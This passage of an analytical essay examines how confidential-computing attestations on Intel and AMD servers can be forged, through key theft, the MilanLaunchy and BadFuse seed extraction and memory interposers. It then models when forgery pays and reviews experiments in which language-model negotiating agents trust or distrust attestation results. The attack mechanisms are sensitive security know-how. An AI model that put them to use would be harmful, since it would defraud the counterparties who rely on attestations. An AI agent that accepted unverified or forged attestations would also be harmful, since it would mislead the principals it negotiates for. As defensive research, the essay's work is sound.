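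Enforcement can also fail unnoticed when the buyer's agent relies on outdated data. To check an Intel attestation, the agent needs Intel's current list of trusted versions, the identity of the genuine Quoting Enclave, and the revocation lists. According to Intel's *infrastructure setup*, operators have to set up a caching service for this data, and a cache may return an older copy. The seller's machine may still be trusted in that copy, so the buyer's agent should download the data directly instead of accepting it from the seller.

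On AMD processors, a version number doesn't always show whether a machine has a fix. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a flaw that AMD fixed in November and December 2025. The attestation shows the fix as a single bit in a separate field, and on Milan the boot loader's version did not change. A buyer's agent that checked only that version could not have told a patched Milan machine from an unpatched one.

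### Why a stolen key can keep signing

New firmware does not disable a key that someone has already copied. The thief can use the key on any computer, and the vendor's certificate still links the key to a genuine chip. Only verifiers can make the key useless. They must reject either the firmware version in its certificate or, once the vendor has revoked the certificate, the certificate itself.

Rejecting old versions works even if nobody knows which keys the attackers took. Suppose a flaw exposed the keys of every machine running version 7 or earlier, and version 8 fixes the flaw. A verifier that accepts only version 8 rejects all the stolen keys, along with those of honest owners who have not yet updated. Honest owners can update, but the attackers can't calculate a version 8 key from a version 7 key.

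This does not work against TEE.fail, because no firmware version prevents the theft. Intel could raise the security version and certify a new PCK for every machine, but a seller with an interposer could extract that one too. A new key would help if the machine had since moved to a secure place, but not if it was still in the seller's office. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a post on Intel's community forum, Elod asked what recovery Intel supports after such a leak and whether it requires a full TCB Recovery.

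The vendor can still revoke an individual chip's certificate. Intel publishes lists of revoked PCK certificates, and AMD's key service also has a revocation list. But someone first has to discover which chip the stolen key came from, and a seller who has extracted a key will not report it. The forged attestation doesn't help, because it looks the same as a genuine one.

The buyer might become suspicious after the sale, on finding that the real books don't match the verdict. They could give Intel the chip's identifier, but Intel would have trouble telling whether the seller had forged the attestation or had fed false books to a genuine enclave. Intel might reasonably refuse to revoke the certificate on that evidence. Even if it agreed, revocation would protect only later buyers, because the first one has already paid.

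Revocation is even harder for AMD keys whose certificates omit the chip's identifier, because a verifier can't use the certificate to reject a single suspect machine. Intel's old EPID scheme had the same drawback.

### The theft of Milan's root seed

AMD introduced versioned keys so that an attestation would prove which firmware the machine was running. Its earlier SEV products gave each chip one signing key that never changed. In 2019, *Insecure Until Proven Updated* showed that an attacker could install old, flawed firmware, extract this key and then sign attestations for any firmware version. The title of the 2026 paper on Milan, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, alludes to that paper.

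On SEV-SNP, each chip has a secret root seed. Security versions run from 0 to 255, and permanent code in the chip (the boot ROM) hashes the root seed 255 − v times before passing it to firmware of version v. Version 3 gets the seed after 252 hashes, and version 4 gets it after 251. Firmware of version 4 can hash its seed once more to get the version 3 seed, but firmware of version 3 would have to reverse a hash to get the version 4 seed, which is infeasible. An attestation signed with a version 4 key should therefore prove that the machine has at least version 4. The real chip repeats this process for its boot loader, its SEV firmware and its microcode.

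The attack on Milan has two stages. The first, MilanLaunchy, lets a host run its own code on the Secure Processor. Milan's boot ROM checks AMD's signature on the encrypted firmware, but not on the decrypted program that the processor runs. An attacker can therefore change the program by changing the decryption key, without invalidating the signature. Nearly all wrong keys produce gibberish, but the attacker needs to control only the first instruction, which can jump to other code. Finding a suitable key takes a few minutes on average.

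AMD had disclosed the underlying flaw in 2021. It stopped distributing encrypted firmware for Milan and raised the boot loader's security version. But AMD can't change the boot ROM, and nothing prevents a host from reinstalling the old firmware, so MilanLaunchy still works. By itself, though, it exposes only the seed for the lowest version. A buyer who requires a sensible minimum version would reject attestations signed with keys from that seed, which is how AMD intended versioned keys to limit the damage.

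The second stage, BadFuse, defeats them. The chip stores the root seed in fuses, tiny links that represent a 0 when intact and a 1 when blown. After reading the seed at startup, the boot ROM blocks anything else from reading it until the next power cycle. But firmware could still blow more fuses, and the researchers used this to get the seed in two ways.

The quicker way uses an undocumented feature that lets the chip accept another public key in place of AMD's. The attacker records their own key in the fuses and signs firmware labelled version 255. The boot ROM applies no hashes for that version, so the firmware receives the equivalent of the root seed.

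The other way is to read the seed one bit at a time. The attacker blows one of its fuses, restarts the machine and checks whether the signing key has changed. If the key has changed, the bit was a 0; otherwise it was already a 1. After all 256 bits, the attacker has the whole seed. The chip's own copy no longer works because every fuse is blown, but AMD's certificates still match the original seed.

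A forger who has the root seed can calculate the signing key for any firmware version, including versions that AMD has not yet released. An attestation from a Milan chip therefore no longer proves that the machine has current firmware, or even that the chip is running. Raising the minimum version after every AMD bulletin doesn't protect a buyer, because the forger can sign for the new minimum too. The attack requires control of the host's software and firmware but no physical access, and the researchers have published the source code. A seller could carry it out on a second-hand server.

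AMD replied in April 2026 that no action was necessary. Its expert reasoned that BadFuse depends on MilanLaunchy, which exploits a flaw that AMD had already disclosed. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) calls MilanLaunchy a legacy attack and says it is not possible on modern firmware. This does little to protect the buyer, because the seller chooses which firmware to install. AMD's 2021 repair protected remote verifiers only as long as old firmware could not reveal newer keys, and BadFuse makes old firmware reveal them.

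The buyer can refuse Milan, which AMD sells as the EPYC 7003 series. Each AMD product line has its own root key, so the buyer's agent only has to remove Milan's key from its list of trusted keys. Later processors also check a hash of the decrypted firmware, which stops MilanLaunchy, and the researchers demonstrated BadFuse only on Milan.

It makes sense to refuse a Milan server that the operator did not buy new, even if it is now in a good data centre. Researchers showed in 2021 that someone with physical access could extract the same seed by disturbing the chip's voltage. A previous owner could have done this years ago, and the seed would still produce valid signatures under an identifier that a reputable company has since endorsed.

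### Flaws that need new hardware

Firmware can add a missing check, but it can't alter circuits or permanent code:

| Flaw | Repair on existing chips | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microcode signature check (AMD) | New microcode and, on some machines, new SEV firmware | Owners have to install it; the attestation shows whether they have |
| Fabricked (AMD) | Secure Processor firmware with the missing check | Owners have to install it, and verifiers have to require it |
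| MilanLaunchy (AMD) | A higher firmware version since 2021 | A host can still reinstall the old firmware |
| BadFuse (AMD Milan) | None | A forger can sign for any firmware version |
| Deterministic memory encryption (Intel and AMD) | None that stops interposers | A host with an interposer can steal keys |

For BadFuse, the researchers recommend that future chips block writes to the seed's fuses. They also suggest checks to detect a partly altered seed. Milan already has such checks, but AMD left them switched off. Another proposal is to derive the signing key from a hash of the firmware, so that malicious firmware gets the wrong key whatever version number it carries. This would end SEV-SNP's support for returning to older firmware and prevent AMD from issuing several releases under one security version.

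No update will protect existing chips from interposers, and neither company seems to have announced server memory encryption that avoids repeated ciphertexts. Intel (2026) advertises "post-quantum ready" memory encryption, which is meant to resist future quantum computers, but a stronger cipher would not stop TEE.fail if the same data still gave the same ciphertext.

Intel plans to drop SGX in favour of TDX after the Diamond Rapids generation of Xeon server processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. SGX enclaves currently sign TDX's attestations too, so Intel will need to keep the signing keys somewhere else. If it keeps them out of ordinary memory, an interposer could no longer read them, but DDRop would remain a threat because it forges a measurement without stealing a key.

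### The signature algorithms

All these repairs assume that nobody can calculate a secret key from the matching public key, and recent warnings cast some doubt on that. Intel and AMD both sign attestations with ECDSA, which relies on elliptic curves. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that on December 2, 2026 three US agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and did not say which algorithms were affected. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit curves such as P-256 are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, because the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators to look for them but accepted the larger P-384 as a stopgap. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, since earlier NSA guidance already specified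 P-384. Valsorda's reading seems somewhat more likely because Chrome, as Garrett points out, will stop trusting P-256 in certificates that sign other certificates but still accepts 2048-bit RSA there. The choice of curve matters here because AMD signs attestations with P-384, while Intel has used P-256 for its attestations and the certificates behind them. Anyone who could afford to break P-256 could forge an Intel attestation without an Intel machine, and revoking individual chips would not help. The NSA (2026) warns that algorithms built into hardware may be difficult or impossible to update, so some owners may have to replace their machines. Tom's Hardware reports that Intel will add post-quantum cryptography to its confidential computing products, but neither Intel nor AMD seems to have announced a date for post-quantum attestation.

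## How the size of the deal changes the incentive to forge

Forging an attestation costs about the same whatever the attestation is for, but the gain depends on the size of the deal. A forgery that would lose money in a $40,000 deal could make millions in the sale of the company. The deal size above which forging is profitable depends on the cost of forging, the chance of detection and the penalty, and on plausible figures it is far below $4m.

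### The forging condition

Let G be the seller's gain if the buyer believes a false claim, and F the cost of forging the attestation. Let d be the chance that someone detects the fraud, and L the penalty. If nobody detects it, which happens with probability 1 − d, the seller keeps G. If someone does, the seller loses G and also pays L. The seller spends F in either case, so forging pays on average if

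(1 − d)G − dL > F

Adding dL to both sides and dividing by 1 − d gives

G > (F + dL) / (1 − d)

The right-hand side is the forging threshold, the gain above which forging pays.

In the company sale, G is $4m. The other figures have to be guesses. Suppose F is $50,000 for an engineer and a server, d is 10% and L is $200,000. The threshold is then

($50,000 + 0.1 × $200,000) / 0.9 ≈ $78,000

A seller with $40,000 to gain would lose $34,000 on average by forging, while a seller with $4m to gain would make about $3.5m. These results rest on guesses, but forging for $4m would still pay even if the cost of forging (F) and the loss if caught (L) were both fifty times as large, because the gain needed to break even would be slightly below $4m. Changing only one figure would deter the $4m forgery if F rose to about $3.6m, L to about $35.5m, or the chance of being caught (d) to about 94%.

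The calculation assumes the seller cares only about the average outcome. A seller who dreads prison would want a larger gain to take the risk, and many would not forge at any price.

### Who holds the machine

If the server is in the seller's office, nearly all of the $50,000 is for labour and the server itself, since an interposer's parts are cheap. In a cloud company's data centre the seller also has to bribe someone, and the same formula gives a rough price for the bribe. Suppose a technician has a 30% chance of getting caught, and would then lose both the bribe and a career worth $2m. The technician should refuse anything below

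(0.3 × $2m) / 0.7 ≈ $857,000

If the seller pays this on top of the $50,000 and faces a 30% risk of detection, the threshold rises to about $1.4m. That is almost eighteen times the threshold in the office, but the $4m forgery is still profitable.

An attack that needs more people is much harder to afford. If the seller had to bribe three technicians at the same price, the threshold would be about $3.8m, and bribing a fourth would make the forgery unprofitable. DDRop is worrying partly because one technician might be able to make the brief visit alone.

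### Reusing and selling a key

A seller who steals a key with TEE.fail can reuse it in other deals. If the seller spreads the $50,000 over ten deals, the cost per deal is $5,000 and the threshold falls to about $28,000. More deals lower the threshold further, but never below dL / (1 − d), which is about $22,000 here. For a seller who already has a key from an earlier fraud, the threshold is at this minimum from the start, because the $50,000 is already spent.

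Each use of the key also risks exposing it. If each forgery has a 10% chance of detection and verifiers reject the chip after the first detected fraud, the forger will succeed nine times on average before being caught. So even a key that would otherwise work forever lowers the threshold only to about $28,000.

This limit protects small deals quite well. Take the supplier who overstates its stock to win $500 orders, and suppose it loses $1,000 when a customer catches it. Each forged claim is worth

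0.9 × $500 − 0.1 × $1,000 = $350

on average. Ten such orders bring in $3,500, far less than the key cost. If a detected fraud ends the supplier's use of the key, forging pays only if the chance of detection is below about 1% per order. But if customers never compare notes and nobody rejects the chip, the supplier recovers its $50,000 after 143 orders.

The forger can also sell forgeries to others, for whom F is the price. A seller who stands to gain $4m could pay the forger about $3.6m, but the market price would probably be much lower, because copying a key costs nothing. SGAxe signed attestations on Twitter for free. A forger who used TEE.fail can hand over a copy of the key, while one who relies on DDRop or Mior could sell only individual attestations, all of which would show the same chip. In either case, the customer acquires an accomplice who could blackmail them later, which is a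 real risk when the gain is $4m.

### Whether anyone finds out

In the company sale, the lie is almost certain to come out because the buyer receives the real books after closing. The 10% is therefore the chance that the buyer proves the fraud and recovers the money. That figure may well be too low, because the buyer probably wouldn't have to prove whether the seller forged the attestation or fed false books to a genuine enclave. The seller presented a false statement either way. If d is 50%, the threshold rises to $300,000, and the penalty needed to deter the $4m forgery falls from $35.5m to $3.9m.

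Recovering the money matters most when detection is likely. Suppose the seller has moved the proceeds out of reach and keeps G even if caught. Forging is then profitable if G − dL > F, so the threshold for G is F + dL. This lowers the threshold from $78,000 to $70,000 when d is 10%, but from $2.3m to $230,000 when d is 90%. A buyer who is likely to discover a lie but can't get the money back is therefore much less protected than one who can.

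Other lies may never be discovered. A seller's agent might present an attestation that a rival has bid $13m, or that the seller's instructions forbid any price below $13m. The buyer has no reason to see the seller's correspondence afterwards, so d is close to zero. The threshold is then just the cost of forging, $50,000, and the size of the penalty makes no difference.

A BuilderNet operator who traded ahead of users could similarly profit from many small gains. According to Chuang and colleagues, BuilderNet processes millions of dollars in value each month, and no single user would have an obvious loss to investigate.

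### What the forger has to lose

The penalty, L, includes fines, legal costs and lost business. It deters only people who can pay it. A seller who sets up a shell company for the sale and dissolves it afterwards may have almost nothing to lose, which lowers the threshold to about $56,000. A large cloud company is at the other extreme, and its future enclave business is the penalty in the NDAI limit.

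So far L has been a fixed sum, but damages usually grow with the loss. Suppose a detected forger has to return the gain and pay twice as much again, so that L = 2G. The condition becomes

(1 − 3d)G > F

With d at 10%, the threshold is about $71,000, much as before. But if d is at least one third, the left side is zero or negative, and forging doesn't pay however large the deal is. In the company sale, the seller, if caught, would have to return $4m and pay another $8m, which many sellers couldn't do. So large deals are more tempting mainly because a forger's assets don't grow with the deal.

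| Situation | Forging threshold |
| --- | --- |
| F = $50,000, d = 10%, L = $200,000 | $78,000 |
| The seller spreads F over ten deals | $28,000 per deal |
| The seller already has a stolen key | $22,000 |
| Nobody will ever discover the lie | $50,000 |
| The seller has nothing to lose | $56,000 |
| d = 50% | $300,000 |
| d = 90%, and the buyer recovers the money | $2.3m |
| d = 90%, but the seller keeps the money | $230,000 |
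| The seller bribes one technician in a data centre | $1.4m |

### Lies that cost more as they grow

The economics paper *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) lists three deterrents to lying. The forging condition already includes two of them, the work of manipulating evidence and the penalty that may follow a later check. The third is that people dislike lying, even when it takes no work and carries no penalty.

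In Kartik's model, a speaker wants a listener to think highly of them, and each increase in the size of a lie is harder for the speaker than the last. Almost everyone exaggerates. The listener expects this and corrects for it, so an honest speaker would seem worse than they are. But because there is a highest possible claim, speakers near the top can't exaggerate enough to stand out, and they all make the same few claims. As lying gets easier, more speakers make those claims and the listener learns less.

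The revenue program has only two verdicts, so a seller with excellent revenue can't use it to distinguish itself from a forger. If every seller with low revenue can afford to forge, a favourable verdict gives the buyer no information, and the buyer should pay the original $12.4m. Forging is still profitable at that price, because the forger's company is worth only $10m.

*Optimal Contracts Under Costly State Falsification* (Lacker and Weinberg, 1989) studies contracts in which one party can falsify their income at a cost. Among contracts that give this party no reason to falsify, the best one usually sets a fixed payment for low reported incomes, then changes the payment by less than a dollar for each extra dollar reported. In the company sale, by contrast, one more dollar of revenue can raise the price by $4m. A price that rose gradually with revenue would give a seller just below the set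 level much less reason to lie.

*Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) covers the problem closest to the buyer's. Its main example is a regulator that tests cars for emissions when manufacturers can install devices that cheat the test. Perez-Richet and Skreta find that the regulator should often set the pass mark above the standard it wants cars to meet.

A buyer can deter forgery by sellers it doesn't want by setting the pass mark above the revenue it needs. Suppose the buyer wants revenue of at least $20m, a favourable verdict is worth $4m to the seller, and each $1m of fictitious revenue costs the seller $500,000 to fake. With a pass mark of $20m, a seller with $19m would cheat, because it costs only $500,000. With a pass mark of $28m, the same seller would have to spend $4.5m, which is more than the verdict is worth, so it would not cheat. A seller with $22m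 would still cheat, because reaching the pass mark would cost it $3m, but the buyer wants that company anyway. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification, and the test works because only sellers who deserve to pass find it worthwhile to cheat.

If cheating is cheaper, they recommend sometimes passing those who deserve to fail, to reduce the gain from cheating. This would not work in the company sale, because with a threshold of $78,000, the buyer would have to offer about $13.9m to a seller who admitted to low revenue.

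Raising the pass mark or making the price rise gradually with revenue works better against false books than against forged attestations. A larger lie in the books takes more work, because each extra million of fictitious sales needs more invoices and perhaps more accomplices. But a seller with a stolen key can sign a claim of $100m in revenue as easily as one of $21m. Raising the pass mark then has no effect, and a gradual price is little help because the forger can claim whatever revenue brings the highest price.

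Perez-Richet and Skreta also studied tests that can detect falsification. These help most when falsification is cheap, and if it costs nothing, they are the only way to get useful information. However, the decision maker in their model sees the falsification before deciding. Location evidence can help the buyer this way if it exposes a key from the wrong machine before they pay, but finding the real books after closing comes too late to affect the decision.

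### Forgeries outside the laboratory

There seems to be no public case of anyone forging an SGX, TDX or SEV-SNP attestation for profit. This is only weak evidence that nobody has, because a good forgery looks genuine and the common attacks leave few traces. Also, few enclave-backed claims may have been worth forging so far.

The closest case is the theft of about $1.7m on June 22, 2026 from Taiko, a blockchain built on top of Ethereum. Taiko's bridge holds users' funds on Ethereum and releases them when an approved program in an SGX enclave has signed a statement of what happened on Taiko. BlockSec's *~$4.1M Lost* (2026) attributes the theft to two mistakes. Taiko's developers had published on GitHub the private key that marks enclave programs as theirs, and the contract that verified attestations did not check whether debugging was on.

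The attacker used the leaked key to start the approved program with debugging on. The processor issued a genuine attestation with the right measurement, because the measurement does not cover the debugging setting. The attacker then read the enclave's own signing key from its memory and used it to sign a statement about events that had never happened. The bridge accepted the statement and paid out.

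The theft shows that criminals will attack a system that pays out based on an enclave's attestation. Nobody broke SGX or stole a key from Intel, and a verifier that made all five of the buyer's checks would have rejected the attestation used, because the third check covers debugging.

The Taiko theft also shows how little detection can matter. The Defiant's *Taiko Bridge Drained $1.7M After SGX Signing Key Left Exposed on GitHub* reports that people noticed the theft the same day and Taiko halted block production. But BeInCrypto's *Taiko Exploit Adds to June Tally of Over 20 Crypto Hacks* (2026) reports that the attacker still held 870 ether and had sent 1.99 million of Taiko's own tokens to an exchange. The theft was almost certain to be detected, but the attacker kept most or all of the gain and would face a penalty only if identified.

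There is clearer evidence of a trade in stolen attestation keys on phones. Android phones can also attest that they are genuine and unmodified, using keys that the manufacturer installs in a package called a keybox. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* says that a keybox is often just a file that the phone imports into its secure hardware. Guardsquare (2026), a security company, reports that leaked keyboxes circulate through forums, social media groups and software for modifying phones. The people who share them keep changing where and how they do so, to delay revocation. A forger with a server key would face the same trade-off, because each new user adds income but also makes detection more likely.

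Licel's *The Device Passes Attestation. The Attacker Says Thanks* (2026) adds that leaked keyboxes let criminals defeat the online identity checks that financial firms use. Licel, which sells a product that detects these keyboxes, says it typically spots them two months before others do. It has a commercial reason to exaggerate, but its account fits Guardsquare's. Phone keys are probably easier to steal than server keys if they leak as files, but these cases show that people will use stolen attestation keys for fraud.

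Criminals are also willing to tamper with hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Store-bought hardware crypto wallets had secret chips installed* describes an October 2026 investigation into Ledger wallets, small devices that store the keys to cryptocurrency. Some resellers in Southeast Asia and Europe had sold wallets with hidden mobile-network chips that sent out the owners' recovery phrases. The thieves had reportedly taken at least $93m. The scheme involved designing a circuit, installing it and getting it to victims through the supply chain. Someone selling servers with interposers inside would need much the same skills, although the wallet thefts did not involve attestation.

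### Whether AI is making forgery cheaper

AI systems now find flaws in code close to enclaves, though nobody seems to have reported one forging an attestation. Intel's account of the 2025 TDX review, *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*, lists Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM among Google's methods, along with manual review and custom tools. The review found five vulnerabilities and 35 lesser problems, but it is unclear how much the AI contributed.

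A stronger example came on November 30, 2026. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) reports that the company, working with an internal AI model, found a flaw in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware. Anthropic warned that the fix could take months to reach machines in use. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic AI Uncovers Critical Server Firmware Bug Missed for 18 Years*, credits Google with finding the flaw too. Fabricked and Mior both needed control of the boot firmware, so similar flaws might help an attacker who can't install their own firmware, although this one is not in an enclave.

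Researchers are also building AI agents for the specialised work behind enclave attacks. *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (2026) noted in May that nobody had systematically studied using language models to discover side channels. *uGen* (2026), also from May, presents agents that write demonstrations of attacks on processors. In November, *ProcReverser* (2026) presented agents that reverse-engineer processors, and *Mjolnir* (2026) presented agents that look for flaws in root-of-trust firmware, the kind of code that AMD's Secure Processor runs. AI may save a forger the most work in reverse engineering, which took up much of the effort in the 2026 attacks on AMD because researchers had to explore millions of undocumented settings.

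Vendors can use the same tools. In *Securing Hardware and Software for the AI Era with Project Glasswing*, Intel says it will use Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to scan drivers and firmware, and will try it on some hardware. If Intel finds a flaw first and verifiers enforce the fix, the forger gains nothing from that flaw. This doesn't help against interposers, which no update can stop.

If AI did most of the engineer's work and F fell from $50,000 to $5,000, the threshold would fall from about $78,000 to $28,000. This would make no difference to the buyer of the company, because a $4m forgery already pays. It would matter in deals where a lie is worth between $28,000 and $78,000, because the cost of an engineer currently makes forgery unprofitable in those deals.

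## How a counterparty should discount an enclave-backed claim

The buyer of the company can't tell a good forgery from a genuine attestation, but they can estimate how many sellers with low revenue would forge one and lower the price to match. If all of those sellers would forge whenever it was profitable, an attestation from the seller's own server would add nothing to a claim worth $4m. The attestation is worth more if few of them would forge one, or if the buyer can get a safeguard that makes forgery unprofitable.

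### Updating on a valid attestation

The earlier calculation, in which half of the low-revenue sellers forged, works for any share q. If every seller with high revenue presents a valid attestation, Bayes' rule changes the buyer's 60% belief to

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4q)

Suppose 600 of 1,000 sellers have high revenue and all 600 attest to it. If q, the chance that a low-revenue seller forges an attestation, is 1%, four of the other 400 forge one, so 600 of the 604 attestations are true. The fair price is $10m plus $4m times the probability the buyer assigns to the seller having high revenue.

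| Low-revenue sellers who forge (q) | Attestations per 1,000 sellers | Belief that revenue is high | Fair price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 600 genuine, 4 forged | 99.3% | $13.97m |
| 10% | 600 genuine, 40 forged | 93.8% | $13.75m |
| 50% | 600 genuine, 200 forged | 75% | $13.0m |
| 100% | 600 genuine, 400 forged | 60% | $12.4m |

The buyer's starting belief matters too. If only 20% of such companies had high revenue, a q of 10% would leave the buyer 71% confident in the claim instead of 94%. Reaching the same confidence in a less likely claim therefore requires a more secure enclave.

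A buyer who is unsure of q can use its average. If there is a 20% chance that a secret attack is circulating, and half of the low-revenue sellers would then use it, the average is 10%.

The buyer should also count every other way a low-revenue seller could get a favourable verdict, such as altered execution, a bug in the program or false books. Suppose 1% of low-revenue sellers would forge the attestation and another 10% would feed false books to a genuine enclave. The buyer's belief in the claim is then 93.2%, and a perfectly secure enclave would raise the fair price by only about $23,000. Xie (2026) argues similarly in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* that when software agents trade with each other, verification reduces suspicion only about the propositions it covers.

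### How the discount changes the decision to forge

So far q has been a given number, but it depends on the price, because a sceptical buyer reduces the forger's gain. A forger who would have collected $4m extra from a trusting buyer collects only $2.4m if the buyer expects every low-revenue seller to forge. That leaves three cases:

- If the forging threshold is above $4m, nobody forges, even when the buyer believes the attestation completely.
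- If the threshold is below $2.4m, every low-revenue seller forges. The attestation adds nothing, and the buyer should pay $12.4m as before.
- Between $2.4m and $4m, some forge. If nobody did, the buyer would pay $14m and forging would pay. If everybody did, the price would fall to $12.4m and forging would lose money. The share settles where the forger's gain equals the threshold.

Writing T for the threshold in millions of dollars, that share satisfies

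4 × 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4q) = T

which gives

q = 6/T − 1.5

At a threshold of $3m, half of the low-revenue sellers forge and the fair price is $13m. At $3.5m, 21% forge and the fair price is $13.5m. Throughout this range, the buyer should pay $10m plus the threshold, so they don't have to estimate q.

By the same reasoning, the discount depends on the size of the deal. With the threshold held at $3m, a buyer can fully believe a claim worth up to that amount. For claims worth between $3m and $5m, the attestation should never add more than $3m to the price. Above $5m, it adds nothing to the buyer's original 60%. For a server in the seller's office, where the estimated threshold was $78,000, the buyer can fully believe claims worth up to $78,000, and the attestation adds nothing above about $130,000.

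This fits a more general result in economics that higher stakes can make a signal less informative, which *Suspicious Perfection* (2026) attributes to earlier work by Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik. *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (2026) summarises the reason: as stakes rise, signals reveal less about people's quality and more about their ability to game the signals.

### What the three cases assume

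The three cases assume that sellers care only about average profit, that buyers pay the full expected value, and that every honest seller has an attestation. If one in ten honest sellers can't produce an attestation, perhaps because they have no suitable server, the buyer shouldn't treat a missing one as proof of low revenue.

The assumption I expect to fail most badly is that all low-revenue sellers have the same threshold. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) models people who can falsify evidence but differ in their ability to game the system and their discomfort with lying. If only 20% of low-revenue sellers would ever forge, the buyer's belief can't fall below 88% and the fair price can't fall below $13.5m, however cheap forgery becomes. For a server in the seller's office, the fair price therefore depends less on the enclave than on what share of low-revenue sellers would commit a $4m fraud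 if they could. The buyer has to guess that share, and for a stranger both 20% and 100% seem defensible.

A buyer may also do better by promising in advance to pay a little less than the fair price. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies a decision maker who relies on data that people can manipulate. A decision maker who keeps adjusting to the manipulation eventually reaches a rule that is correct for the data people produce in response to it. But a rule that responds less strongly to the data is more accurate, because it gives people less reason to manipulate the data.

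The effect is unusually sharp in the company sale. At a threshold of $3m, half of the low-revenue sellers forge if the buyer pays $13m. If the buyer could commit to paying $12.99m, forging would lose money and nobody would do it. Honest sellers would receive only $10,000 less, and the buyer would get a $14m company every time.

The promise to underpay is hard to keep. Once every attestation is genuine, a rival bidder can offer $13.5m and still expect a profit, which makes forgery worthwhile again. Frankel and Kartik likewise treat the fully adjusted rule as the likely result of competition. The promise might work for a company that makes many acquisitions and faces few rivals. It doesn't help when the threshold is $78,000, since no honest seller would accept $10.08m for a company worth $14m.

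### How language models respond to attestations

An agent negotiating for the buyer would have to apply this reasoning, and there is little evidence that language models do so unprompted. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, March 2026) reports the closest experiment, which tested ten models in a negotiation like the one in NDAI, the proposal for selling inventions inside an enclave.

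In an earlier experiment, researchers had language models play the board game Diplomacy, in which players make secret alliances. They expected enclaves to produce more alliances, but the players formed fewer and weaker ones. The researchers suspected that the models couldn't detect whether their environment was secure, since a model runs the same way inside an enclave as outside and gets information about its environment only from its prompt.

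In the experiment, each model acted as an inventor's agent. A buyer's agent asked for the invention's full technical details, and the model wrote one reply. There were four versions of the prompt:

1. The model is not in an enclave, and others may see or keep its messages.
2. The model is in an enclave that deletes everything if there is no deal. It has no way to check this.
3. The prompt makes the same claim, but the model must call a verification tool before it replies. The tool reports a valid Intel TDX attestation, an up-to-date machine and a matching measurement.
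4. The prompt is the same as in version 3, but the tool reports that the attestation failed.

With ten inventions and five repetitions, this made 2,000 runs. Another model compared each reply with a list of the invention's secrets and scored it from 0 (nothing disclosed) to 1 (everything disclosed).

| Model | Told no enclave | Told enclave | Attestation passed | Attestation failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
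| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Grok 3 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Grok 4 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.01 |

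A failed attestation made all ten models disclose less, even less than when they were told there was no enclave. GPT-5.2, the least cautious, disclosed more after a failure than Claude Opus 4.6 did after a pass.

A passed attestation had no consistent effect. Seven models disclosed more than they did on the unsupported claim, and three disclosed less. Averaged over all the models, the unsupported claim raised disclosure from 0.303 to 0.445, and the passed attestation raised it only to 0.468. Bottazzi and Park conclude that current models can detect signs of danger but can't reliably verify safety.

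I am less sure about the second half of that conclusion. Version 3 differs from version 2 in both the attestation and the instruction to use a tool, and some models may have handled the tool badly. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had a median score of zero after a pass, so at least half of their replies disclosed essentially nothing. They may have been distrustful, or they may have reported the check and neglected the buyer's question. The comparison between versions 3 and 4 is cleaner because only the tool's result changed, and every model responded to that change in the sensible direction.

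The experiment also used no real enclave or attestation, and it measured willingness to share a secret rather than willingness to believe a verdict. Forgery is more worrying for the buyer of the company, because a forged TDX attestation would produce the same tool result as in version 3, and an agent that trusts every pass would accept it.

### Whether agents discount by stake

Bottazzi and Park did not vary the stakes. Their prompt mentioned that enclaves fully protect inventions only up to a certain value, but no version told the model whether its invention was above that value. So the experiment can't show whether a model would trust the same attestation less in a $4m deal than in a $40,000 one.

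Work on advice and advertising comes somewhat closer. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, gave models short stories in which someone earns a stated reward for recommending a product. They varied the reward and the speaker's trustworthiness, then compared the models' judgements with those of an ideal reasoner. The correlation was 0.91 for GPT-4o. But when three models judged 300 real YouTube sponsorships, the correlations were all below 0.2. Prompting the models to consider the speaker's intentions and incentives helped, but the highest correlation was only 0.31. These models are now old, but the problem remains.

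*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models on tasks that included choosing the best of several online listings, one of them a scam. Malicious advice cut the average success rate from about 71% to 31%. Yet when asked to rate the advised action, the models generally rated bad advice as harmful. They could evaluate the advice but mostly didn't do so before following it.

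In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), language models bargained over household goods worth no more than $5. The side with private information usually misled the other. The uninformed side was slightly too willing to believe claims it couldn't check, but it still got the better price because it opened with tough offers and the informed side conceded too much. This is somewhat reassuring, but the result may not carry over to company sales.

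None of this shows that an agent will discount claims according to the stake, so I think the buyer should leave the calculation to ordinary software. The software can use the value of the claim, the host and the estimated threshold to work out the most that the attestation justifies paying. It can then give the agent that figure as a fixed budget, which Stephenson and colleagues already recommend to limit agents' payment errors.

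### What the buyer can ask for

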